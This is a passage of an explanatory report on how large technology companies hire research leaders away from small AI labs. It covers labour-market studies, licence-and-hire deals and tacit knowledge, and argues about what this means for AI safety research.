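# When large companies hire away the research leaders of small AI labs: tacit knowledge, institutional memory and safety

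## What small labs do and how large companies hire from them

Large American technology companies recruit senior artificial intelligence (AI) researchers from universities, nonprofit institutes and start-ups, sometimes individually and sometimes most of a team at once. One worry is that small labs lose knowledge they cannot easily rebuild, and that AI safety (the work of finding, understanding and preventing harmful behaviour in AI systems) suffers as a result. In this report, a small lab is one that builds or studies AI with far less money and computing power than the largest companies have. A research leader is anyone who sets such a lab's technical direction or runs one of its main projects, whatever their job title.

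Suppose Ruth, a senior developer, runs model training at a small lab with about sixty staff. A recruiter from a large American company writes to offer her several times her salary, and more computing power for her own experiments in a month than her lab can rent in a year. The recruiter also asks which colleagues she would like to bring. Her lab has her code, and most of her results are in shared folders. But Ruth is the one who remembers why the team threw out a batch of web text last spring, and which alarming bumps on a training chart are usually harmless. She does nothing wrong by reading the message. It is harder to say whether anyone besides her employer should mind if she accepts, and the answer depends on facts about labs like hers.

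### Four kinds of small lab

A university group consists of professors, students and a few engineers, and it produces trained researchers as well as papers. Stanford University's Marin project is one such group that also builds language models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, count Marin among the few "fully open" efforts, which publish a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) together with the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. In their tests, Marin's 32-billion-parameter model trailed their own on mathematics and code and roughly matched it on general-knowledge questions, so a university can still build a respectable model of moderate size. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US federal allocation for non-defence academic AI research was $1.5 billion,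 the same amount Google spent on a single subsidiary, DeepMind. According to the same work, industry was producing 90 percent of notable AI models by 2024.

The best-known nonprofit institute of this sort is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. It makes the Olmo language models and publishes everything that goes into them, so outsiders can do research they couldn't do on a closed model, such as tracing a piece of the model's reasoning back to the text it learned from.

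Independent safety organisations mostly study models that others build. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how long and how difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. It provides measurements by people who do not work for the model's developer, though it often needs the developer's cooperation to get access.

Some small labs are start-ups, such as Inflection AI, which Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded in 2022. It built its own language models and a chatbot called Pi, designed to be emotionally perceptive. Start-ups can try out products that bigger firms have neglected, although the bigger firms may copy whatever works. Start-ups are small only compared with those firms. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites Inflection funding rounds of $225 million and $1.3 billion.

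These kinds of lab overlap. *Olmo 3* lists several of its authors, including Ai2's then chief executive, Ali Farhadi, under both Ai2 and the University of Washington, so a departure from one can disrupt the other.

### What a research leader decides

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Ai2's previous generation of models, divides the work of building a language model into training data, pretraining, post-training and evaluation. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Ettinger and colleagues describe in unusual detail how this work went for Olmo 3, and their account shows where somebody like Ruth has to make decisions.

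Building a model starts with choosing the data. The Olmo team gathered a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and drew from it a training mix of about 6 trillion. A leader decides which sources to include, in what proportions, and how often to repeat the best documents. No small lab can test every option at full size, so the team trains miniature models on different mixes and assumes that the mix that does best at small scale will also do best at large scale. This assumption is unreliable. Miniature models often score no better than chance on hard tests, and a small gap between two mixes may be noise, so someone has to judge which results to believe.

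The main training of the largest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. This included a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and another on long documents. Researchers have to decide how strongly the model should adjust itself at each step (the learning rate), when to stop, and what to do when the training error suddenly jumps. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes such jumps as a frequent and costly problem that can leave the finished model worse. Some choices are also counterintuitive. The Olmo 3 team gave its 32-billion-parameter model a higher peak learning rate than its 7-billion-parameter one and noted that this looked odd, though larger batches of data partly offset the higher rate.

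In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse. They first train it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for answers that meet a set standard. This took Ettinger and colleagues about nine days. They concede that the theory behind post-training, especially the reward step, is less developed, so they had to try several settings to find good ones. For the first step alone, they tested four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours. After the first release, they continued their best reward-based run for another 21 days, which produced the improved Olmo 3.1 Think.

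Labs evaluate their models throughout this work, and even choosing the tests takes judgement. The Olmo team grouped its benchmarks with a statistical method, using the scores of 70 outside models, then moved a few by hand because the method had mixed tests of different formats. Whoever picks the tests largely decides what the lab counts as progress, including whether it looks for harmful behaviour at all.

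The whole sequence lasted about 56 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost $2.75 million. At that price, a wasted week on the full cluster costs roughly $340,000. The total excludes the team's earlier work developing its recipe on smaller models, which probably gives a leader much of the experience that makes her worth hiring. The Axios article *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists what the most coveted researchers bring beyond papers and code: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other sought-after scientists. The last of these explains why Ruth's recruiter asked about her colleagues.

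### The forms a move can take

In an individual hire, one person changes employer, as when Meta hired the chief executive of the start-up Safe Superintelligence in 2025. Several separate departures could have most of the same effects as the departure of a team. Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, counted four co-founders who left another start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, within about a year, although nobody bought the company or hired its founders as a group.

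A researcher with a joint appointment takes a company post and keeps a university one. Three of the researchers whom Microsoft hired from Ai2 in 2026 were to keep their professorships at the University of Washington, GeekWire reported in *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, an analysis of AI researchers' careers and pay, found that the share of academics' income from secondary employment of various kinds began to rise around 2017. The professor stays in the university's staff directory, but how much the university loses depends on how many days a week she still works there and what the company lets her discuss with students.

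A group hire takes several members of one team at about the same time. It differs from a string of separate departures mostly in timing. When people leave one by one, their remaining colleagues can absorb some of what they knew. In a group hire those colleagues leave too, so the lab has only its files and people who worked less closely with the team. The Ai2 case became a group hire, as GeekWire later reported that ten or more former staff and researchers had joined Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo project.

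In the most elaborate form, the licence-and-hire deal, a company hires a start-up's leaders and pays to license its technology but does not buy the start-up. Hutchinson calls this a "pracquisition", short for "practically an acquisition", and distinguishes it from the older acquihire, in which a company bought a whole start-up mainly for its engineers. An acquihire paid every shareholder. In a licence-and-hire deal, much of the money goes to the people who move, while investors and remaining staff share a licence fee that is usually far smaller than the proceeds of a sale. The licence also gives the start-up's board something to show investors who might otherwise sue. The main attraction for the hiring company is speed. US law requires companies to notify regulators of large acquisitions and then wait, but a deal that does not transfer control avoids the wait.

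Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 became the model for later deals of this kind. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined its terms in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft hired almost the entire team, took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims about the hiring. It also loosened the terms of an existing line of credit. Hutchinson gives the prices as about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver.

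Microsoft also agreed to assign some of the people it had just hired to give Inflection engineering and technical support for a transition period. The parties evidently thought that Inflection might need help from the people who had made its code and models, even though it still owned them. The British regulator reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly unless somebody keeps developing it, so the team is the core of the business. It concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger even if nothing else changes hands. It still cleared the deal because it found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

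### Why "poaching" is a loaded word

Describing the hiring of Ruth as "poaching" treats her as game taken from her lab's land. In *The Ethics of Lateral Hiring*, Gardner, Stansbury and Hart (2010) call the word a pejorative label for an employer's deliberate effort to identify, approach and hire people who work elsewhere, and they prefer a neutral term. They argue that powerful employers built up the norm against the practice to control their own staff. They see no ethical breach as long as the hiring company neither deceives anyone nor breaks the law. In Vanderbilt University's *Poaching Allowed?*, Gardner went further and likened complaints about lost employees to feudal claims of ownership.

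Past attempts to stop such hiring give their view some support. In 2009 the US Justice Department opened an investigation of Google, Apple and other companies over alleged agreements not to recruit each other's employees. Vanderbilt University (2010) quotes Gardner, who compares such agreements to petrol stations on one corner agreeing to keep prices high. In both cases the people who lose money, whether employees or drivers, have no say in the agreement.

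Still, the argument only partly fits small labs. Gardner and colleagues had powerful employers in mind, but here the employer losing people is the weaker party. Their point about Ruth's freedom still holds, but their suspicion of her employer's motives is less persuasive when that employer is a nonprofit that gives its work away. The worry about safety can apply even when nobody has acted wrongly, because a move can be fair to everyone who signs the contract and still leave other people worse off.

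In hiring away, the new employer makes the first approach to someone who already has a job. Ordinary job mobility also includes people who apply for posts, graduates who finish their degrees, and staff who leave because the money has run out. Outsiders often cannot tell these apart, since few people publish the first email. People can also leave for more than one reason, and at Ai2, GeekWire's sources linked the exits partly to a change in how the institute's main funder awards money. "Hiring away" is therefore the better term where nobody has shown misconduct. Apple has alleged misconduct in a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires.

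### The claim in five premises

The worry about Ruth's offer combines five factual claims, and the conclusion about safety depends on all of them. For instance, her departure could badly hurt her lab but leave safety overall unchanged or improved.

1. Research leaders leave small labs for large companies in numbers that matter. Evidence against this would be a low rate of departure once the famous names are set aside, or a comparable flow of experienced people in the other direction. Moves between giants do not count either way. When Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in 2026, no small lab lost anybody, whatever the headlines about a talent war.

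2. Much of what these leaders know is unwritten. The clearest evidence against it would be a team of outsiders who took a lab's published data, code and notes and built a model of equal quality without once asking the original developers for help. Fully open models offer the fairest test, because their makers have already written down so much.

3. The lab cannot soon rebuild what it lost. "Soon" needs a yardstick, and the lab's own earlier pace is a reasonable one: about eleven months separated the papers on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. If a lab lost its leaders and then produced a successor of the expected quality on roughly its old schedule, with its remaining staff and new recruits, that would count heavily against the premise. A new release alone would not, since the departed leaders may have finished most of the work before they went.

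4. Part of the lost knowledge bears on safety. Some of what Ruth knows plainly does not, such as how to keep a thousand chips busy. The premise would fail if the rest were similar, or if the safety-relevant part were common knowledge in the field that any competent replacement would bring along. It would gain support from cases in which a lab dropped a safety test or a line of safety research because nobody left could carry it on.

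5. The gain at the hiring company does not make up for the loss. This is the hardest of the five to test, because the loss happens partly in public and the gain mostly behind closed doors. Evidence against it would be researchers who do more safety work after they move, or who change how a widely used product behaves, or who go on publishing methods that small labs can use. A company's statement that it hired them to build safer AI is evidence of intention only. Even good records would leave a problem of comparison, since a safer chatbot with millions of users and an open model that hundreds of outside researchers can take apart do not share an obvious unit.

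## Which researchers leave for large companies, and why

Nobody keeps a public count of messages like the one Ruth received, but economists can track who pays researchers' salaries from year to year, and two large studies from 2026 do this. They support the first premise for universities, with some awkward qualifications about who leaves. For start-ups and nonprofit institutes, the evidence is mostly individual cases.

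### How often academics leave

*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the more thorough of the two studies, follows the job histories and quarterly earnings of about 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Its four economists used a database of academic papers to find people who had published mainly in AI or a neighbouring topic, then looked for them in the payroll records that US employers file with state unemployment insurance offices. Because a name and a university's address often fit several people, they checked which candidates had drawn a salary from that university within two years of the paper.

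Payroll records avoid a problem with earlier counts, which tracked researchers through their papers. Researchers publish much less after they leave a university, so those counts lost track of many of them just as they left.

The share of academics who leave for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, it rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. At the 2021 rate, a university group with fifteen researchers under 40 would lose about one of them to industry each year. The share of researchers in the sample who worked in industry also rose, from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent by 2019, but it is a poor measure of how many people labs are losing because the field also grew quickly and some newcomers may have gone straight to companies.

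Whether that is a lot depends on who leaves. People enter the sample with their first published paper, so it includes PhD students on a university's payroll. A student who graduates and takes a job at Amazon looks the same in the data as a team leader whom Amazon hired away. Older academics, who are more likely to run a lab, seldom leave. The median academic in the sample was about 42, and combining that with the two departure rates puts the rate for people over 40 at very roughly 1 percent a year. (In AI, admittedly, plenty of people run major projects in their thirties.)

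In this paper, "industry" means any employer other than colleges, universities and certain training schools, including hospitals, hedge funds and independent nonprofits. A professor who moved from the University of Washington to the Allen Institute would count as leaving for industry, but her later move from the institute to Microsoft would not count as a departure. Among researchers who left for industry, those under 30 went mostly to technical services and information firms, which include much of the technology industry, while those over 45 tended to go into health care.

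The economists separate out large, established firms, defined as those with at least 1,000 employees that are at least 20 years old. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate of moves to these firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent after 2017, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed at 2.6 percent. The economists connect this with the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers kept improving with more data and computing power, which favoured companies that had plenty of both.

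That explanation is plausible, but part of the jump could come from how companies are classified. Google turned 20 in 2018. If the Census Bureau dates the company from its founding, Google's new hires would have started counting as hires by an established firm that year, even if nobody's behavior had changed. Facebook, founded in 2004, would not have qualified as established at any point in the data. The total rate still rose, so young researchers did leave more often, and only their destinations are in doubt.

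*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses job histories from online professional profiles to follow about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. Among those with PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from about 61 percent to 47 percent between 2005 and 2020. The share at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5 percent to 11 percent. These six companies therefore account for less than half of the fourteen points that academia lost. Most of the PhDs who did not stay in academia worked for other employers.

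Neither study covers the current hiring boom, since the payroll data end in 2021 and the placement figures in 2020. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* and the paper by Miserocchi and her co-authors are also both working papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

### Whom the companies want

Ruth's recruiter may well have found her through her papers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that each additional AI paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of working at one of the six giants, an increase of about 7 percent over the average chance. This alone doesn't prove much, because able people both write more papers and get more job offers. To separate the effect of papers from that of ability, the researchers used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes every submission public, including rejected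 ones, along with the referees' reports.

Papers near the borderline get similar scores, so luck partly decides which ones the conference accepts. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, the researchers compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. A year later, acceptance had raised the chance of moving to one of the giants by about 3 percentage points. Over the following two years the effect was between 4.5 and 6.7 points, and it was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance moved men towards the giants and women towards tenure-track university posts. These estimates assume that the matched authors would otherwise have had similar careers, but the researchers could match them only on what they could observe.

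The result is awkward for labs that publish everything, because publishing is much of the purpose of a university group or an open institute, and each accepted paper also gives richer employers a name to approach. The giants sponsor the conference almost every year, which gives them a chance to recruit there. Publishing AI papers also predicted moves to the giants among people already working in academia or at smaller companies. This finding is the closest either study comes to measuring how large companies hire from start-ups, but it does not give a departure rate.

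Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues measured how researchers moved between universities and industry in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), amid concern that a brain drain could limit what society gains from AI research. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain and two other co-authors used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, to study these moves again. They found that leading researchers had moved to industry in significant numbers over the previous decade, particularly to major technology firms, and that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to go.

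The 2025 paper is also the source of the estimate that some researchers are "100 times more likely" to leave than others. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay that Bruce Schneier wrote with Nathan Sanders for *Nature*, explains that the figure compares researchers about five years into their careers who have some of the most-cited work with ten-year veterans who have average citations. In a statistical model built on nearly seven million papers, the first group is 100 times as likely as the second to move to industry in the following year.

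The ratio combines the effects of career stage and reputation, because the two groups differ in both. It also compares researchers who are relatively likely to leave with researchers who are very unlikely to, so it does not mean that stars are 100 times as likely to leave as a typical researcher. The number of departures can be modest even when the ratio is this large. If, hypothetically, one in 2,000 of the veterans left each year, one in twenty of the young stars would leave.

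Still, the pattern makes the low departure rate among older academics less reassuring. Strong researchers start to run projects about five years into their careers. A lab that loses one at that point loses one of its next leaders, and a count of departures among established leaders doesn't include that loss.

### Fewer papers, more patents

A researcher who joins Google usually publishes less than before, so the colleagues she left behind can't read most of her new work. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* compared academics who moved to industry with others of the same age and field who moved between academic jobs. Using only people who changed jobs helps rule out differences between people who move and people who stay.

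Three years after the move, researchers who had gone to industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year than those who had stayed in academia, and they wrote about 65 percent fewer papers. Their patents rose by 530 percent, but from a low base, and their chance of producing any patent rose by only 6 percentage points. For most movers, then, patents did not replace the missing papers.

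The two groups had been on similar paths before the move, so the change of employer probably caused much of the fall. But some researchers may have chosen industry because they were already tired of writing papers, and a comparison like this cannot fully rule that out.

Miserocchi and colleagues found something similar when they compared people who joined the six giants with people who took tenure-track posts. After five years, the giants' recruits were publishing 57 percent less overall and 46 percent less in AI. The researchers estimate that the public loses roughly 1,050 AI papers a year as a result. They warn that the true figure could be lower, because people hoping for a job at Google may publish unusually fast beforehand, which would exaggerate the later drop. It could also be higher, because recruits whose output was already rising would have published even more had they stayed.

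Studies agree less about the quality of the work these researchers still publish. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that movers' work tends to become less novel and less influential. Yet Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined large companies published a greater number of highly cited AI papers than before, but fewer in other areas of computer science. Both findings could be right if a few company papers attract a lot of attention while the ordinary ones attract less than the researchers' earlier work did. Citations also reflect only the work that a company allows its staff to publish.

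### What the offers contain

Pay is the easiest part of an offer to measure. According to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the pay threshold for the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In academia, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to roughly $1.5 million. The true gap is probably wider, because the payroll data leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares.

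Few researchers who move get anything like the sums in the headlines. In the decade to 2021, men doing AI research averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. Researchers who left for industry ended up earning about 63 percent more than comparable people who moved between academic jobs. A rise of that size is much more typical, and it is still a good reason to change employer.

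Those sums have since become far larger. Schneier on Security cites a report that Meta offered $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) mentions reports of Meta packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and even billions. The amounts researchers eventually received may differ from these reported offers.

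Taken at face value, $250 million over four years is $62.5 million a year. That is more than twenty times the 2021 threshold for the top 1 percent in industry, even after adjusting for inflation. One year of it would pay for the 56-day training of Olmo 3 more than twenty times over. But it is less than 0.02 percent of the $380 billion that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent on building AI tools in 2025. A nonprofit can't compete by matching such offers.

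Schneier and Sanders think the companies are making a mistake as well. They argue that important science comes from teams, and cite evidence that papers by larger collaborations have more impact. If they are right, a star researcher's pay overstates what her lab loses when she leaves alone. But by the same reasoning, a company that hires her whole team takes much more than the sum of its members' individual talents.

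Shares make it harder to compare employers. A young start-up can give its founding staff shares that may one day be worth billions, or nothing. Kahn and Goldman explain that Google and Meta grant shares that researchers can turn into cash sooner, sometimes within months. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed listing on the stock market, and a researcher who joins before a listing could profit from it. An employee of a newer start-up might have to wait much longer, and a nonprofit has no shares to offer.

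Computing power also matters, because it limits which ideas a researcher can test. New start-ups have few customers to serve, so they can devote most of their chips to research, but they may struggle to get enough chips because Nvidia gives priority to customers who buy in volume. If Ruth has an idea that can be tested only at large scale, she might never find out whether it is right if she turns down a large company's offer.

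Researchers also told Axios that they care about influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Axios reported that some also consider whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly. Schneier and Sanders cite research which found that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower than similar jobs that forbid it. An open lab could use that preference to keep someone whose outside offer is a little higher than her salary, but it wouldn't do much against an offer of $62.5 million a year.

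Some researchers also have reason to move soon because they expect AI systems to take over more of the work of developing AI, which would make their own skills less valuable. If they wait, the next offer may be smaller or may never come. Others want to be at a leading company during what they think will be the decisive years. These beliefs can change people's behaviour even if they turn out to be false.

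It is hard to tell how much each reason matters, because the same few companies offer most of these attractions together. A researcher who says she moved for the computing power has usually received a large raise too. Employers also find it hard to judge recruits' motives. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission.

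### What drives people out

Some researchers would leave their lab even without an offer from a large company. A company that hires one of them has not caused the lab's loss.

Researchers at US universities have several reasons to look elsewhere. Schneier on Security describes massive losses of federal funding, along with threats of investigation and sanction. Pay has been a problem for longer. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that the average earnings of academic AI researchers fell by 22 percent in real terms between 2001 and 2021. Much of that fall probably comes from growing numbers of PhD students and adjunct teachers in the sample, who pulled the average down. Faculty pay across all subjects barely changed over the same period, but flat pay becomes less attractive when salaries outside universities are rising.

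The pressures at start-ups are more personal. When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, in the summer of 2026, she said that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that an unclear product direction had frustrated some of them, though the problem had since eased. The researcher thought that money explained most of the departures.

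Researchers often leave for both kinds of reason. A researcher may put up with an uncertain grant or a vague strategy for years and leave only when another employer makes an offer. At Ai2, too, a change in funding preceded an approach from a much richer employer. In such cases, the old employer's troubles and the new employer's money were probably both necessary.

### Start-ups that lost their founders

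Group hiring began well before the current boom. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his lab and moved there with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Two years later Uber "cleaned out Carnegie Mellon's robotics lab", according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called this sort of hiring a tragedy of the commons. Each company gains by hiring a professor, but all eventually lose the experts that professor would have trained.

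More recently the same thing has happened even to well-funded start-ups. Inflection AI was about two years old and had raised $1.5 billion from investors when Microsoft hired nearly its whole team in the licence-and-hire deal of March 2024. This is the clearest case of a lab losing its research leadership all at once.

Google made a similar deal with Character.AI later that year. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, had left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company after Google was slow to release such products. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that he returned in 2024 under a licensing deal that valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion. Axios reports that Google paid more than $2 billion and got Shazeer and part of his team. Unlike Inflection, Character.AI kept many of its people, but it lost the founder whose research reputation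 had set it apart.

The loss at Safe Superintelligence was narrower. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion for the company in 2024. Meta hired the start-up's chief executive and co-founder, Daniel Gross, in 2025, but Sutskever stayed. He has suggested that the company might release no product until it has found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable, so its staff matter to the larger question about safety. Gross, however, was not its scientific leader, and losing a chief executive who handles much of the business differs from losing the person who chooses the experiments.

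Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders between late 2025 and August 2026. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had raised about $2 billion for the lab in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late that year. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. At least two other researchers were leaving the same week, one of them also for OpenAI. Lilian Weng had left by August 2026, and The Information reported that she too was rejoining OpenAI, to work on using AI systems to improve future ones.

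The parties dispute how Zoph left. The publication Core Memory reported that Murati told staff the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. She also said the hiring had been in preparation for several weeks. Outsiders cannot say with confidence whether he was dismissed, resigned or both.

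Kahn and Goldman's source suggested a further motive, that Simo saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. That is one person's guess about a rival's intentions. But whatever OpenAI intended, a start-up that loses its founders may also lose the investors who would have paid for their replacements.

Even a rich start-up like Thinking Machines has far less to spend than Meta. Its $2 billion would have covered eight packages of $250 million, with nothing left for chips or other salaries.

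### Large companies lose people too

Some researchers also leave the largest companies for smaller ones. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google again, for OpenAI, where he was to lead research on model architecture. He had stayed about two years after Google paid more than $2 billion to bring him and some of his colleagues back. Two days after Shazeer announced his move, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

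Google has more computing power than almost anybody, but Hindustan Times reports that former employees have said its researchers must navigate internal politics to get access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer shares before a stock market listing, while Google's shares have traded publicly for years.

Meta has also had trouble keeping researchers, even with its enormous offers. According to Axios, several researchers it recruited for its superintelligence group soon left, some for OpenAI. OpenAI lost Zoph a second time within months of rehiring him. So a large company that hires a small lab's leader may not keep her for long, and the benefit it expected from her could go to a third employer.

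Such turnover suggests that losing people is not a sign of bad management, which is some comfort to small labs. Departures can still multiply at a lab of any size, because one or two prominent hires help a company attract others and a prominent departure can prompt more, as Axios noted of the moves that June. In a lab of sixty people, it takes fewer departures than in a larger lab to leave a project with no staff.

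### Traffic in the other direction

Start-ups also attract experienced people from large companies, so a small lab that loses a leader could hope to find a replacement of similar standing. Murati, Zoph, Metz and Weng had all worked at OpenAI before they founded Thinking Machines, though OpenAI later hired back three of the start-up's co-founders. Shazeer left Google to start Character.AI, and Sutskever left OpenAI before starting Safe Superintelligence. Researchers therefore move in both directions between large companies and start-ups of this kind, but that doesn't help a start-up whose founders all leave in the same year.

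Some academics who leave probably return as well. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that about 70 percent of those who left academia remained in industry within five years, so a fair number may have gone back. Others never leave completely. From 2017 to 2021, 11.5 percent of academic AI researchers held more than one job, up from 9.9 percent in the years before. The true share is probably higher because the payroll records miss most consulting work.

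These returns have not come close to offsetting the departures, or new researchers' preference for industry. The academic share of AI researchers fell from 52 percent in 2001 to 32 percent in 2019. A returning professor also may not go back to the lab she left, where her former students may have graduated and her project may have ended.

Independent nonprofits are in a weaker position to recruit than universities or start-ups. They have no founder's shares to attract someone from OpenAI, and usually no tenure to offer someone who wants to return to academia. Some experienced people surely join them anyway because they believe in the work, but the payroll study can't show how many, since it counts nonprofits as part of industry.

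## What researchers know that is never written down

A lab that cannot replace someone like Ruth has to rely on her code, her shared folders and whatever her colleagues learned from her. The harm to the lab depends on how much she knew but never wrote down. Sociologists have studied this kind of unwritten knowledge in physics laboratories since the 1970s, and their findings largely support the second premise. The speed at which AI companies copy each other's methods counts against it, although that evidence comes mainly from companies much richer than a university group or a nonprofit.

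### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summed this up as the fact that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but can't explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career looking for tacit knowledge in laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact, but that nobody has put, or could put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions.

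In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted this knowledge by what keeps it unwritten. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because the people who have it wanted to keep it secret, had no time, or did not realise that anyone needed telling. Ruth's memory of why her team threw out a batch of web text is relational, because two sentences in a shared folder would have preserved it.

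Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on a person's own body and brain. AI research probably involves less of it than experimental physics does, because so much of the work happens on a screen. Still, a researcher who has watched hundreds of training charts may notice that one looks wrong before she can say why.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's book, Collins locates this knowledge in society and thinks individuals draw on it. One example is an AI researcher's sense of which results others in her field will find convincing. That sense changes as the field does, so a written guide would soon be out of date.

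A departure affects these kinds of knowledge differently. An experienced recruit from another lab brings most of the field's collective knowledge and her own trained eye, but she does not know why Ruth's team threw out the web text. Relational knowledge like this is therefore the hardest kind to replace by hiring, although it would have been the easiest to write down.

### The laser that nobody built from the papers

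The classic evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. It was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

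In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each one to name others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found none. He interviewed the researchers at length and toured their laboratories, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped the technique reach Britain.

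Collins's study was a fair test of written instructions because a laser either works or it doesn't. Several people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, even with access to preprints and internal reports, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two. Four of the twelve transfers of information Collins mapped involved people moving for a long period. On this evidence, a company that hires a lab's researchers gets knowledge it could not get by reading their papers.

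Scientists sometimes withheld knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contained enough to prove that you had done the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

The people who built the lasers often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the shape impossible to make, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well. Collins gives another example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show how long the wire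 should be, so people who had only the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working.

Collins did not rule out that the written record could be enough. He also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and noted that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced design.

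### Twenty years for one measurement

Collins's later case took much longer. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire has an extremely high quality factor, or Q, which means that once a sapphire crystal starts vibrating, it keeps ringing for a very long time. This interested physicists who needed mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. The Russians had measured a Q of up to 400 million at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not measure a Q above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure.

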